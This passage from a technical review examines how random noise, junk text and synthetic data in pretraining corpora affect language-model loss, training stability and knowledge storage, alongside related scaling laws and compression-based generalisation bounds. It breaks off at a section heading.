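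### How much noise can a model memorise?

Noise could also take up capacity that a model needs for language. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training GPT-style models on uniform random tokens. Random tokens have no pattern to generalise from, so a model can beat uniform guessing only by memorising particular sequences. The total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

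A random token from GPT-2's vocabulary contains about 15.6 bits of information. Ru and colleagues added about 420 million noise tokens to their corpus for the 5% noise rate, and training went through them about 23 times. Memorising them all would take 6.6 billion bits, but a model with 124 million parameters has a capacity of about 450 million bits, so it could memorise at most 7% of the noise, even if it learned nothing about English. This fits Ru and colleagues' observation that the loss on the noise in the training set fell very slowly. If random text appears only once, memorising it doesn't lower the loss on later noise.

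Junk that resembles useful text may take up more of a model's capacity. In an experiment from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), seven-eighths of the training data was junk. When the junk imitated random facts, models stored much less useful knowledge unless training lasted much longer. Adding a special token to the useful documents reduced the damage. An ideal model would also benefit from such a token, because the token immediately identifies the kind of document. Mohri and colleagues similarly suggest that junk harms larger models less because they can distinguish it from ordinary text.

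### Noise inside documents costs more

The argument about whole documents gives a much weaker bound when the noise is scattered within documents. Suppose each token of every training document is overwritten independently with probability α, as in one of the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. A clean document of n tokens then keeps at least (1 − α)^n times its clean probability, so the extra loss is at most ln(1/(1 − α)) per token. At 10% noise, that limit is 0.105 nats per token, compared with 0.00005 when the noise comes as whole documents of 2,048 tokens.

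Even an ideal model can't avoid most of this harm. If it recognises that the text so far is clean, the next token still has a 10% chance of being noise, so the model has to reserve about a tenth of its probability for noise at every position.

Longer stretches of noise fall between these two cases. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues overwrote spans of 5 to 20 tokens. At a 10% noise rate, a sequence of 2,048 tokens contains roughly 16 such spans, so a new one starts after about 1 in 115 clean tokens. Within clean text, an ideal model needs to assign only that much probability to noise, which raises its loss there by about 0.009 nats per token.

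Scattered noise also damages the context a model learns from. If noise overwrites "France" in "The capital of France is", the training example no longer contains the word that determines the answer. Inserted noise leaves the word in place, but the model has to learn which tokens to ignore.

### Proposition 1 of Ru and colleagues

Ru and colleagues give a different explanation for the small rise in loss. A clean model's average loss is −ln p_c on clean text and −ln p_n on noise, where p_c and p_n are the probabilities corresponding to those losses. Training on the mixture changes these probabilities to p_c − ε and p_n + ε/k, so k is the amount of clean probability the model loses for each unit of noise probability it gains.

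Their Proposition 1 has two main conclusions:

- If α is at most kp_n/(p_c + kp_n), no such trade lowers the loss on the mixture, so the noise does no harm to the best model.
- If α is larger, some trades do lower it. Under further conditions on k, the best ε is at most two or three times η, where η = αp_c − (1 − α)kp_n.

The derivative in their proof shows that, for a fixed k, the best ε is exactly η. Substituting this into the clean loss gives a simpler formula:

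rise in clean loss = ln(1/(1 − α)) − ln(1 + kp_n/p_c)

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. The first term is the ideal model's cost for a whole document, but here it applies to every token. This is because the proposition describes a model by two average probabilities, which leaves out its ability to recognise noise from context. The second term is a discount that depends on k.

The discount needed to match the losses that Guo and colleagues measured grows with the noise rate, from 0.07 nats at 10% noise to 0.26 at 30% and 0.50 at 50%. It would be constant if k depended only on the model and the kind of noise. With the discount that fits 10% noise, the formula predicts a rise of 0.62 nats at 50%, more than three times the measured rise. Incomplete training is unlikely to explain this gap, because the proposition describes the best possible models, and partly trained ones should show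 a larger rise than it predicts.

One could let k vary with the noise rate, but the proposition doesn't determine the value of k. Ru and colleagues calculate k from the losses of trained models and find it is much larger than 1, but their calculation uses the rise in clean loss, which the proposition is supposed to explain.

The paper's lower limit on k has the same problem because it is proportional to the rise. With a clean loss of about 3 nats, a rise of 0.006 and a noise loss of 10.8, the limit is about 15. For 5% noise to do no harm, k would have to be at least 130.

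### The assumption of disjoint supports

Ru and colleagues assume that no prefix occurs in both clean text and noise. This is not strictly true for uniform noise, which gives every possible string a positive probability. But it is nearly true for all but the shortest prefixes, since a given three-token string starts a noise document with probability below one in 100 trillion.

They use the assumption to prove the mixture identity, but the identity follows directly from the contamination formula, whether or not the supports overlap.

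The rest of their proof uses only the identity, so Proposition 1 also covers noise that contradicts clean text. For example, it would apply to a corpus in which "The capital of Australia is" is often followed by "Sydney", even though such noise changes the correct predictions and gibberish barely does. Any difference between the two kinds of noise would have to come from k. The near-absence of shared prefixes does help explain the experiments, but through the argument about whole documents.

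### A test with Gaussian noise

Ru and colleagues tested one prediction of the proposition, that noise with a higher p_n should do less harm. As predicted, their model trained with 5% Gaussian noise, which falls mostly on about 2,000 tokens, had a lower loss on clean text than the one trained with 5% uniform noise.

Gaussian noise is easier to predict after training because its minimum loss is about 7.6 nats, compared with 10.8 for uniform noise. But p_n describes a model trained only on clean text, which has no obvious reason to favour those 2,000 tokens. The result could also mean that the model learns a narrow set of token frequencies faster, after which the noise interferes less with learning English. With only one model for each kind of noise, the difference could be due to chance.

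### Is a second language a kind of noise?

Ru and colleagues also apply the proposition to multilingual models, treating French as noise for a model of English. If each language makes up half the corpus and p_c and p_n are about equal, the formula gives no rise for any k of at least 1. But p_n here is the probability that a model trained only on English assigns to French text, which is surely much lower than p_c.

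Ru and colleagues illustrate the formula by plotting it with assumed values, not by testing it on a trained model. With the second language at 55% of the corpus, k at 1, and losses of 2.9 nats on the first language and 2.8 on the second, the formula gives a rise of about 0.05 nats. If the English model's loss on French were 6 nats instead, it would give a rise of 0.75 nats. They defend the high p_n by arguing that large models have enough spare parameters to learn a second language without harming the first. This is plausible, but it would make spare capacity the main reason the harm is small.

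Experiments with real languages suggest that adding a second language does moderate harm. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on equal amounts of two languages with models trained on one. A score of 0 means that the bilingual model needs twice as many tokens to reach the same loss, so the second language neither helps nor hurts. The average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for languages that don't. If these averages use the same scale as the definition, the bilingual models needed about 2.2 and 2.4 times as many tokens. Some closely related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, helped each other. The researchers estimated most of the scores from other training measurements.

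In another set of experiments, adding languages raised the loss on each language, but less so in larger models. This suggests that limited capacity causes part of the increase.

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of adding a language from the effect of displacing other text. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on English and 29 other languages. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, raising the English share beyond about 40% increased the loss on the other languages. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English, that loss barely changed, even with English at 60% of the corpus.

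They also trained larger models with 40 billion English tokens and 60 billion tokens of other languages. Increasing the number of other languages from 25 to 400 left the English loss at 2.678 nats when each language kept its natural share. When they gave rare languages more weight, the same increase raised the loss from 2.675 to 2.707. As with random text, the main harm seems to come from training on less of the relevant text. But a second language also contains patterns that a model can use, so these results are only weak evidence about pure noise.

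### Using noise to predict noise

Guo and colleagues looked for a cause inside the network. These language models are transformers, in which each position collects information from earlier positions through attention weights that add up to 1. The researchers measured how much of the attention from noise tokens went to earlier noise tokens, and found that this share grew during training in models trained from scratch with 30% noise. They call this "noise self-modeling" and suggest that it makes models vulnerable because the models learn to treat random tokens as clues to other random tokens.

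The evidence for this explanation is indirect. In training, the noise filled whole sequences, so a noise token had only other noise tokens to attend to. To get a meaningful measurement, Guo and colleagues scattered noise through clean text, a mixture these models had never encountered in training. Some attention between noise tokens may also be useful, since a model has to use earlier noise to recognise a noise document. Guo and colleagues didn't change the attention directly to test whether this would lower the clean loss.

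Guo and colleagues found that a short first stage of training on synthetic data, which they call pre-pre-training, reduces both the attention between noise tokens and the clean loss. The data come from 1,000 small recurrent neural networks, which produce a sequence one token at a time while keeping an internal memory. These networks have random weights and were never trained. Their output looks like noise, but each token depends on earlier ones.

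Models that go through this stage learn to ignore noise only once ordinary training is under way. At the start of ordinary training, noise tokens attended to other noise tokens more in the pre-pre-trained models than in models without the extra stage. Within 2,000 steps they did so less, and this difference lasted for the rest of training. It was largest in the later layers.

Dependence between distant tokens seems to matter. When Guo and colleagues replaced the synthetic data with sequences that kept only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples, the benefit almost disappeared. Independent random tokens and the same amount of extra ordinary text also helped little. The benefit shrank when they used fewer than about 100 recurrent networks or made the networks much larger.

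For a 1-billion-parameter model at 15% noise, training first on 65 million synthetic tokens reduced the ordinary training data needed to reach the same final loss by 49%. Counting the synthetic tokens lowers the reduction to about 45%.

Most of the benefit has little to do with noise, because the first stage also helps models that train on clean text. To isolate its effect on noise, we can compare each noisy model with a clean model that had the same first stage. These are the rises in clean loss for the models with 160 million parameters after 10,000 steps:

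| Noise rate | Rise without the first stage (nats) | Rise with the first stage (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| 30% | 0.092 | 0.078 |
| 50% | 0.191 | 0.158 |

The synthetic stage removes roughly a sixth of the increase in loss caused by noise at the two higher rates, without changing the noisy corpus or the size of the model. This suggests that some of the increase comes from how training proceeds rather than from missing data or capacity. But the effect fades with longer training. After 20,000 steps, the increase at 50% noise was 0.150 nats without the synthetic stage and 0.140 with it, and at 10% noise it was 0.023 nats either way.

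## When does noise do more harm than a small rise in loss?

The small rises in loss described in the last two sections come from successful training runs, but other runs diverge. In a run that diverges, the loss may fall for thousands of steps, then jump and never recover. Developers have long suspected that noisy data contributes to divergence, and Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding noise to clean text.

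### Training runs that diverge

The researchers trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on part of the text that Meta used for its Llama 4 models, and inserted random tokens throughout the documents. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats per token above its lowest value so far for at least 600 consecutive steps, so brief spikes didn't count.

Whether training on noisy data diverges depends a lot on chance. Two of four training runs diverged when the same 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained with 15% noise and only the random seed changed. Every setting was therefore run with 20 seeds. On clean data, none of the 20 runs diverged at any model size.

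The kind of noise strongly affected how often training diverged. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 540 million parameters on data with 55% noise, drawn from the full vocabulary of 200,000 tokens or from smaller sets of as few as five. Training diverged more often with smaller sets. Real noise such as hash codes often uses few tokens too. It hardly mattered whether the five tokens each occurred about 12 million times in the clean text or never. Inserting noise between clean tokens caused more failures than overwriting clean tokens.

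They then used the most harmful combination, inserted noise from five tokens, to compare models of different shapes:

| What they increased | Range | Effect on divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Width and depth | 472 million to 5.2 billion parameters | More frequent |
| Width only, at 10 layers | 542 million to 3.4 billion parameters | Little change |
| Depth only, from 5 to 35 layers | 1.1 to 2.5 billion parameters | Much more frequent |

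Higher noise rates also led to more failures at every size. With only 5% noise, the 35-layer model diverged in 3 of 20 runs (15%), so the true rate could be between about 3% and 38%. No runs diverged on clean data, but a difference of three failures would be weak evidence by itself. The overall trend with depth and noise rate is more convincing.

Zhang and colleagues also tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. These models diverged about as often as ordinary ones, even though one might expect a sub-network that receives mostly noise to become unstable.

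### Attention logits

The failures seem to involve the transformer's attention weights. To calculate them, the model compares a query vector q for the current position with a key vector k for each earlier one, and gives each pair a score, called a logit:

logit = (q · k)/√d

where d is the number of entries in each vector. The attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so a position whose logit is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much weight. With very large logits, nearly all the weight can go to a single position, which makes training unstable.

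Earlier research had found that this happens when the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, is too high. Zhang and colleagues compared such failures with those caused by noise, choosing learning rates and noise rates that made runs diverge about equally often. They recorded the largest attention logit after 1,000 steps. On clean data with high learning rates, runs began to diverge in settings where this value exceeded about 4,000. With noisy data and a lower learning rate, the threshold was about 1,800, and the logits stayed below 4,000 even when every run diverged. Both thresholds also held for larger models.

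A developer whose run diverges with a largest logit of 2,500 should therefore suspect the data before the learning rate. But the thresholds don't predict the outcome of a single run, because above the threshold at least one of the 20 runs diverged while others could still succeed. The thresholds also depend on the training setup and the step at which they are measured. The earlier work on high learning rates reported a threshold of 10,000 at step 2,000.

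QK normalisation prevents the logits from growing this way by rescaling the query and key vectors to a standard length before multiplying them. Each vector in these models has 128 entries, so the largest possible logit is √128, or about 11, times the scale factors the model learns. In the 540-million-parameter model, QK normalisation stopped every divergence, even at 70% noise, where all 20 runs had failed without it. Zhang and colleagues still recommend cleaning the data where possible, because noise raised the loss on clean tokens even in stable runs.

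### Does this contradict the GPT-2 results?

Ru and colleagues concluded that random noise does not make training collapse, even at a noise rate of 20%. Zhang and colleagues object that they tested too narrow a range of noise. The two experiments also differed in other ways:

| | Ru and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million and 774 million | 480 million to 5.2 billion |
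| Noise tokens | Nearly the full vocabulary | As few as five tokens |
| Position of noise | One block after the clean text | Scattered through documents |
| Highest noise rate | 20% | 70% |
| Peak learning rate (124-million model for Ru and colleagues) | 0.0006 | 0.0185 |

The results are compatible. None of Zhang and colleagues' 20 runs with 540 million parameters diverged at a noise rate of 30%, even with the most harmful kind of noise, so we would expect a smaller model not to diverge at 20% with a milder kind.

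The learning rates can't be compared directly, because Zhang and colleagues used a scheme that adjusts the rate to the model's width. In its usual form, this scheme would give most weights of the 540-million-parameter model a rate of about 0.0046, still nearly eight times that of the GPT-2 model. The learning rate alone can't explain the failures, since the clean runs were stable at the same rate. But all the noisy runs used the same peak rate, so we don't know how many would have failed at a lower one.

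Their weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, was also much weaker, at 0.0001 compared with 0.1 for GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues traced the large logits to growing query and key vectors, which stronger weight decay might have limited.

The experiments show that noise can make an otherwise stable training setup fail if the setup has a fairly high learning rate and no QK normalisation. They don't measure how often this happens in practice, where noise rarely consists of the same five tokens inserted into every document.

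### Why distribution-shift bounds can't predict divergence

The total variation (TV) bound applies to a given model, and the contamination bound applies to the model with the lowest risk on the mixture. Neither theorem shows whether training will find a model with low risk.

Failed training affects the contamination bound only through the extra term ε/(1 − α), where ε is how far the trained model's risk on the mixture exceeds the minimum. If training diverges, ε is large, and the theorem doesn't limit ε or provide a way to calculate it before training.

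The four runs with 15% noise had the same architecture, clean distribution, noise distribution and noise rate, yet two of them failed. Any formula that uses only these properties gives the same answer for all four. The formula αB/(1 − α) also does not depend on how many different tokens the noise contains, how deep the model is, or whether it uses QK normalisation, all of which affected the divergence rate.

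When noise is scattered through long sequences, the bound is vacuous. It allows for a failed run, but equally so at noise rates where every run succeeded, so it can't be used to predict divergence. A prediction would require a theory of the training process, including how the learning rate and the noise make attention logits grow.

### Junk that looks like useful facts

Noise can also do a lot of harm when training goes smoothly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many facts a model stores, instead of its average loss. They trained models on short biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then used the accuracy of a model's predictions to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

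In one study, GPT-2-style models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but about 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times. At the lower rate, a model with 100 million parameters stores about 100 million bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk. In the main version, the junk consisted of biographies from a pool of 100 million other invented people, so large that the average person in it appeared less than once during training. This table compares the stored useful knowledge with that of a model that saw each fact 100 times without junk:

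| Junk | Times each useful fact appeared | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| Random facts | 100 | As little as 1/20 |
| Random facts | 300 | 1/3 |
| Random facts | 600 | 2/3 |
| Random facts | 1,000 | About 3/4 |
| The same 1,000 people repeated | 100 | No loss |
| Random facts, with useful text marked | 100 | 1/2 |
| Random facts, with useful text marked | 300 | No loss |

A lack of useful text can't explain the loss of knowledge here, because the model with junk was trained on every useful fact as often as the model without it, and for eight times as long in total. With random tokens, by contrast, missing clean text accounted for about four-fifths of the rise in loss.

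Junk biographies likely do harm because they look just like useful ones. The model keeps adjusting its weights to store facts it will probably never see again, and these adjustments interfere with the useful facts. This would explain why repetitive junk did no harm, since the model can quickly learn a thousand biographies, and why a special token at the start of useful text helped.

The contamination bound is vacuous at a noise rate of seven-eighths, so these results don't contradict it. The harm also might not show up in an average loss, because only a few words in a biography state the facts.

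*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) suggests that a small change in a knowledge-rich source's share of the training data can abruptly change how much a model learns from it. Abrupt changes also occur as the model's size changes. The frequency at which learning begins follows a power law in model size, so testing a mixture on a small model could mislead a developer about a large one.

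Researchers have also tried marking sources on real web pages. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's domain name, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before its text during the first 90% of training. The last 10% left the domain names out, because models trained with them throughout did worse without them.

The markers can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested them on artificial languages with known grammars. With a short prompt, models trained with markers were worse at working out the hidden properties of the text. With a longer prompt, they caught up and did better on later tasks. When the source is always given in training, a model apparently learns less about how to infer it.

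### Training on text from other models

Later models may also train on text that earlier models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of repeating this over many generations. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, used it to generate new text, fine-tuned the next model on that text, and so on. According to a Scimex summary, *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse*, nearly all the resulting models tended to repeat phrases.

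Sampling is part of the cause. Suppose a rare word appears once in a corpus of 1,000 words. If a perfect model of that corpus generates 1,000 new words, the rare word is absent with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it is absent, and the next model learns only from the new text and copies its word frequencies, the word never comes back. Real models add further error because they can't represent every distribution and because training is imperfect.

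Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that public discussion of this "model collapse" exaggerates the danger. They found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers, ranging from any rise in loss to the complete disappearance of variety. In an early version of Shumailov and colleagues' language-model experiment, perplexity first rose, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model, so whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition.

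The main objection is that many experiments discard all earlier data after each generation, whereas in reality new text from models is added to existing human text. To see how much this matters, suppose each "model" is only an estimate of an average and generates a new batch of numbers scattered around that estimate.

- If the next model uses only the new batch, every generation adds a sampling error of the same size. After t generations, the expected squared error is t times that of the first model.
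- If the next model uses all the batches so far, the newest batch makes up only 1/t of the data for model t, so it adds only 1/t² as much squared error. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the error of the first model, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

In the second case, the share of real data still falls towards zero, so the noise rate approaches 100%. The contamination bound allows any error at that rate, yet the error rises by at most 64%. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, several groups have concluded from proofs and experiments that richer models behave the same way. Their expected loss grows without limit when new data replace the old, but not when new data are added to the old. The loss also seems to level off if each model trains on only a sample of the accumulated data, although nobody had proved this when Schaeffer and colleagues wrote.

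Rare material is more likely to be lost. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, in a simple model of repeated sampling, complete collapse would take trillions of generations for a corpus as large as all public text. But a word expected to appear once in the new corpus has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation, however large the corpus is. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect some rare material to disappear, and they consider this a more serious threat than models becoming useless.

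### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about a single generation. They studied linear regression on a mixture in which a share α of the examples is synthetic. The inputs have the same distribution in both parts, but the correct values follow one linear rule and the synthetic values another. With d input variables, n examples and random errors of variance σ² in the values, the error on real data is approximately

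σ²d/n + α²c²

when n is much larger than d. Here c² is the average squared difference between the two rules. The first term shrinks with more data and the second doesn't.

With unlimited data, the best fit to the mixture is a weighted average of the two rules, with weight α on the synthetic one. Its predictions are therefore wrong by α times the difference between the rules, and squaring this error gives the second term, α²c².

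For example, with 100 input variables, σ² = c² = 1 and 1% synthetic data, the second term is 0.0001. With a million examples, the first term is also 0.0001, so the total error is 0.0002. Ten times as much data reduces the total only to 0.00011, whereas with purely real data it would fall to 0.00001.

Dohmatob and colleagues describe this as collapse from as little as 1% synthetic data, and the survey *Context Collapse* (2026) puts the figure at 0.1%. The formula has no threshold, though. Any fixed share of synthetic data keeps the error from reaching zero, but if the share is small, the error still falls to a very low level.

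The theorem also applies beyond model-generated text. "Synthetic" here means any training data that don't come from the real distribution, and the harm comes from a different labelling rule on the same inputs. This resembles wrong labels more than random text. A language model can recognise a document of random tokens and predict it separately, but in this regression problem a model can't tell from an input which rule produced its value.

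Dohmatob and colleagues also tested GPT-2-style models on children's stories. They trained one model on the stories, had it write new ones, and trained further models on mixtures of the two. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement that came from more data. They expected the loss to stop falling eventually, but this was a prediction from the theory and not something they observed. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of a larger language model.)

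### What later experiments with synthetic text found

The largest single-generation test of these predictions came a year later. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed ordinary web pages with synthetic text from a 7-billion-parameter model, which either rewrote existing web pages or wrote textbook chapters from a few keywords.

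Rewritten pages alone were no better than ordinary pages. But with large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on ordinary pages. The best share of rewritten text was usually about 30%.

Textbook chapters were less useful. Models trained only on them had a notably higher loss than models trained on web pages. A mixture with one-third textbook chapters gave a lower loss than web pages alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds gave a higher loss. Kang and colleagues therefore describe their evidence on model collapse as mixed.

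One reason for the difference may be that a rewritten page keeps much of the information from the human-written original, while a textbook chapter depends almost entirely on what the generating model learned in training. Pages rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter model were better training data than those rewritten by a 3-billion-parameter model, but using a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement.

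These results don't refute the regression formula, because Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the real part of the mixture has the same distribution as the test data. Kang and colleagues instead used unfiltered web pages as their real data and tested on other collections, including Wikipedia. If the real data differ from the test data, synthetic text can improve the mixture. Kang and colleagues also trained only one generation of models, so they couldn't see harm that builds up over several.

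Research has since shifted from whether to use synthetic text to how to use it safely. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) examines checking the text before training on it, and *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for training language models entirely on synthetic data. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition of "collapse".

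### Wrong labels in image pretraining

Noise may also help a model in one later use and harm it in another. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) pretrained image networks with noise rates of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30%. For some networks, they replaced the labels of ImageNet photographs with random wrong ones. For others, which learned to match images with captions, they swapped captions between images.

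They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features for new tasks. In 14 of these tasks, the classifier's training and test images came from the same distribution. In the others the distribution changed, for example from photographs to sketches.

On the tasks without a shift, average accuracy was slightly higher with 5% or 10% noise in pretraining than with clean labels, but it fell at higher noise rates. On the tasks with a shift, even 5% noise reduced accuracy, and more noise reduced it further. A later study, *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (2024), extended the experiments to a vision transformer and another set of captioned images, and again found that 5% noise helped on tasks without a shift.

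The theory of random label noise does not predict this, because 30% random noise leaves the best classifier for the pretraining task unchanged. But later tasks use the network's internal features, which the noise does change.

Chen and colleagues measured the change by splitting the variation in the features into independent directions. With more noise, the variation was spread over more directions, and the strongest direction accounted for less of it. They suggest that a little extra spread gives a linear classifier more directions to use, while the weaker main direction makes the features less reliable after a shift. A method that adjusts the features using these measures improved accuracy on both kinds of task, which gives the explanation some support.

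Sanyal and colleagues found that networks use irrelevant features to memorise wrong labels, which fits the harm seen after a distribution shift. Random text may have a different effect, since the GPT-2 models trained with it had a lower loss on text from Wikipedia and arXiv.

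## What predicts the cost of a noisy corpus better than a distance between distributions?

The contamination bound uses only the noise rate and the largest possible loss. In the experiments, how much noise hurt performance also depended on how much clean text was left, how large the model was and how long it trained. Scaling laws, which are formulas for a model's loss, can take such quantities into account. They usually use the number of parameters and training tokens, and some now include data quality. Researchers fit them to many small training runs and use them to predict the loss of larger ones.

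### Noise in translation data

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, studied how noise changes the scaling law for models that translate English into German. They fitted the formula

loss = K × (1/D + s)^p

where D is the number of training sentence pairs in millions, p sets how fast the loss falls with more data, K scales the whole curve, and s reflects the model's limited capacity. With little data, the loss falls roughly like 1/D^p. With a great deal of data, it levels off at K × s^p.

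They first filtered ParaCrawl, a collection of about 750 million noisy sentence pairs from the web, keeping about 40% of the pairs. The same exponent, 0.278, fitted the filtered and unfiltered data, but K was 2.13 with the filter and 2.50 without it. When data are scarce, the unfiltered set therefore has to be about 1.8 times as large to give the same loss, since (2.50/2.13)^(1/0.278) ≈ 1.8. With very large datasets, both curves levelled off at nearly the same loss, so filtering made little difference.

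More data can't always make up for noise, though. Bansal and colleagues also corrupted clean data by changing characters, deleting words and mismatching sentences. With this noise in the German output, the fitted loss levels off at 1.98, compared with 0.87 for clean data. The same formula gives a loss of 1.98 for about a million clean pairs, so no amount of the noisy data would do better than those million pairs. We would expect this from scattered noise, because the model has to assign some probability to corrupted outputs.

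Machine-translated training data lowered the exponent itself, from 0.271 with human translations to 0.198 when another model produced the English side from real German sentences. With the machine translations, lowering the loss by 10% takes 70% more data instead of 48% more, so the gap in data needed widens as the target loss falls. A translation model repeats the same mistakes, and these don't average out as random ones do.

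### Turning a noise rate into extra tokens

The formula that Subramanyam and colleagues fitted to their experiments with corrupted documents is part of a more general law. In full, with their exponents renamed, it is

loss = A/N^a + B/(D^b × Q^c) + E

- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^a is the cost of a model of limited size.
- D and Q are, as before, the number of training tokens and the share of intact documents. The middle term is the cost of having limited or corrupted data.
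- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited clean data.
- A, B, a, b and c are constants fitted to the results.

The language models were all the same size, so the results can't separate A/N^a from E. In the earlier fit, the sum of those two terms was 3.439 nats, and the other constants were B = 1,441.5, b = 0.396 and c = 0.401.

To find out how many extra tokens the noise costs, set the loss with D′ tokens of quality Q equal to the loss with D clean tokens. The first and last terms cancel, which leaves

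D′ = D / Q^(c/b)

Suppose a developer wants to match a model trained on 1 billion clean tokens, but 20% of the available documents are corrupted. Then Q is 0.8, c/b is 1.012, and D′ is 1.25 billion, so the developer needs 250 million extra tokens. The corruption raises the loss from 3.834 to 3.870 nats, and the extra tokens bring it back down.

| Corrupted documents | Extra data, language modelling | Extra data, translation |
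|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 8% |
| 20% | 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 102% | 62% |

Only half the tokens in each corrupted document were random, so 20% corrupted documents means about 10% noise tokens.

The formula fits less well for larger corpora. With half the documents corrupted, its prediction is close to the measured rise at 1 billion tokens, but at 10 billion it predicts a rise of 0.05 nats, while the measured rise was 0.087. The table therefore probably understates the rise for large corpora.

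Their test on unseen data doesn't show how well the law predicts new results, because they refitted the constants, and c changed from 0.401 to 0.337. The value of c also depended on the learning rate, and was about 0.39 near their usual rate but 0.18 at a rate five times as high. The constants therefore describe a particular training setup as well as the noise.

### Predicting the results of new mixtures

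In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested their law on training runs they hadn't used to fit it. Nobody knows the noise rate of a real web corpus, so they scored documents with two quality classifiers from the FineWeb and DataComp-LM projects. They then divided the documents into six groups, from the best 5% to the worst 20%.

Their law adds up the information a model gains from each group. A token contributes about 60% less with each step down in quality, and each repetition of a document adds less than the one before. The loss falls as a small power of the total. They fitted the law to 27 runs of models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, then predicted the loss for new mixtures and for models with up to 7 billion parameters. The average error was 0.15%, and the largest was 0.96%.

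Even an average error of 0.15% matters here, because 5% random text raised GPT-2's loss by only about 0.2%. Across 25 new mixtures for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.76, so the predictions accounted for a little over half of the variation. They are accurate enough to rule out poor mixtures but not to choose reliably between similar ones.

The law also gives the share of training tokens to draw from each group. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 500 billion available tokens, the recommended mix for 300 billion training tokens is 55% from the best group and 44% from the second. For a trillion training tokens, it is 40%, 39% and 21% from the best three groups. The model would then read the best documents about 16 times, yet almost nothing would come from the worst 60% of the corpus.

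### Guarantees from compression

A scaling law can be wrong about the next training run. The bounds on a language model's loss that come closest to useful values rely on compression. There are at most 2^k different files of k bits, so a model that fits into a small file is unlikely to match a large training set by luck. For a loss between 0 and B, m independent documents and a file size of k bits chosen in advance, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

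risk ≤ training loss + B × √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

With 8 million documents and a file of 1 million bits, the last term is about 0.21 times B. GPT-2's 124 million weights take up about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each, so the term is more than nine times B.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, made the model file small by training only a limited set of adjustments to random initial weights. They limited the log loss by mixing some uniform guessing into the model's predictions. Their best bound for GPT-2 was 8.4 nats per token, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing. They could guarantee only that the model's top guess was wrong at most 96.4% of the time. These were the first non-vacuous bounds of this kind for a language model, but the compression made the model much worse. Its held-out loss was 7.3 nats, compared with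 3.0 for an ordinary GPT-2, and it often produced ungrammatical text.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead of documents. Tokens in a document aren't independent, so they used an inequality for sequences in which each item may depend on earlier ones. With 1.2 trillion tokens, storing each weight in 2 to 4 bits was enough compression to give bounds better than uniform guessing for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. At 2 bits per weight, LLaMA2-70B takes up 140 billion bits, and the last term is about 0.2B. However, the guarantee is narrower, because it covers new next tokens only after prefixes that occur in the training text.

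*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightens the token-level bound for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. When the loss varies little around what the model itself expects, the bound's main term is proportional to k/m instead of its square root. In the paper's typical example, the bound is 1.8 nats above a training loss of about 2 nats. For Pythia, a family of open language models, the computed bound improved as the models grew.

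These compression bounds are better at explaining why language models generalise than at certifying a particular model. Anyone with 10,000 independent clean documents that the model hasn't seen can measure its loss on them, with a margin of about 0.19 nats at 95% confidence if the maximum loss is 15.4 nats. The bounds also can't predict how much noise raises the loss, because their margin of 1.8 nats is more than nine times the rise that Guo and colleagues measured when half the training sequences were random.

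### From the mixture to clean text

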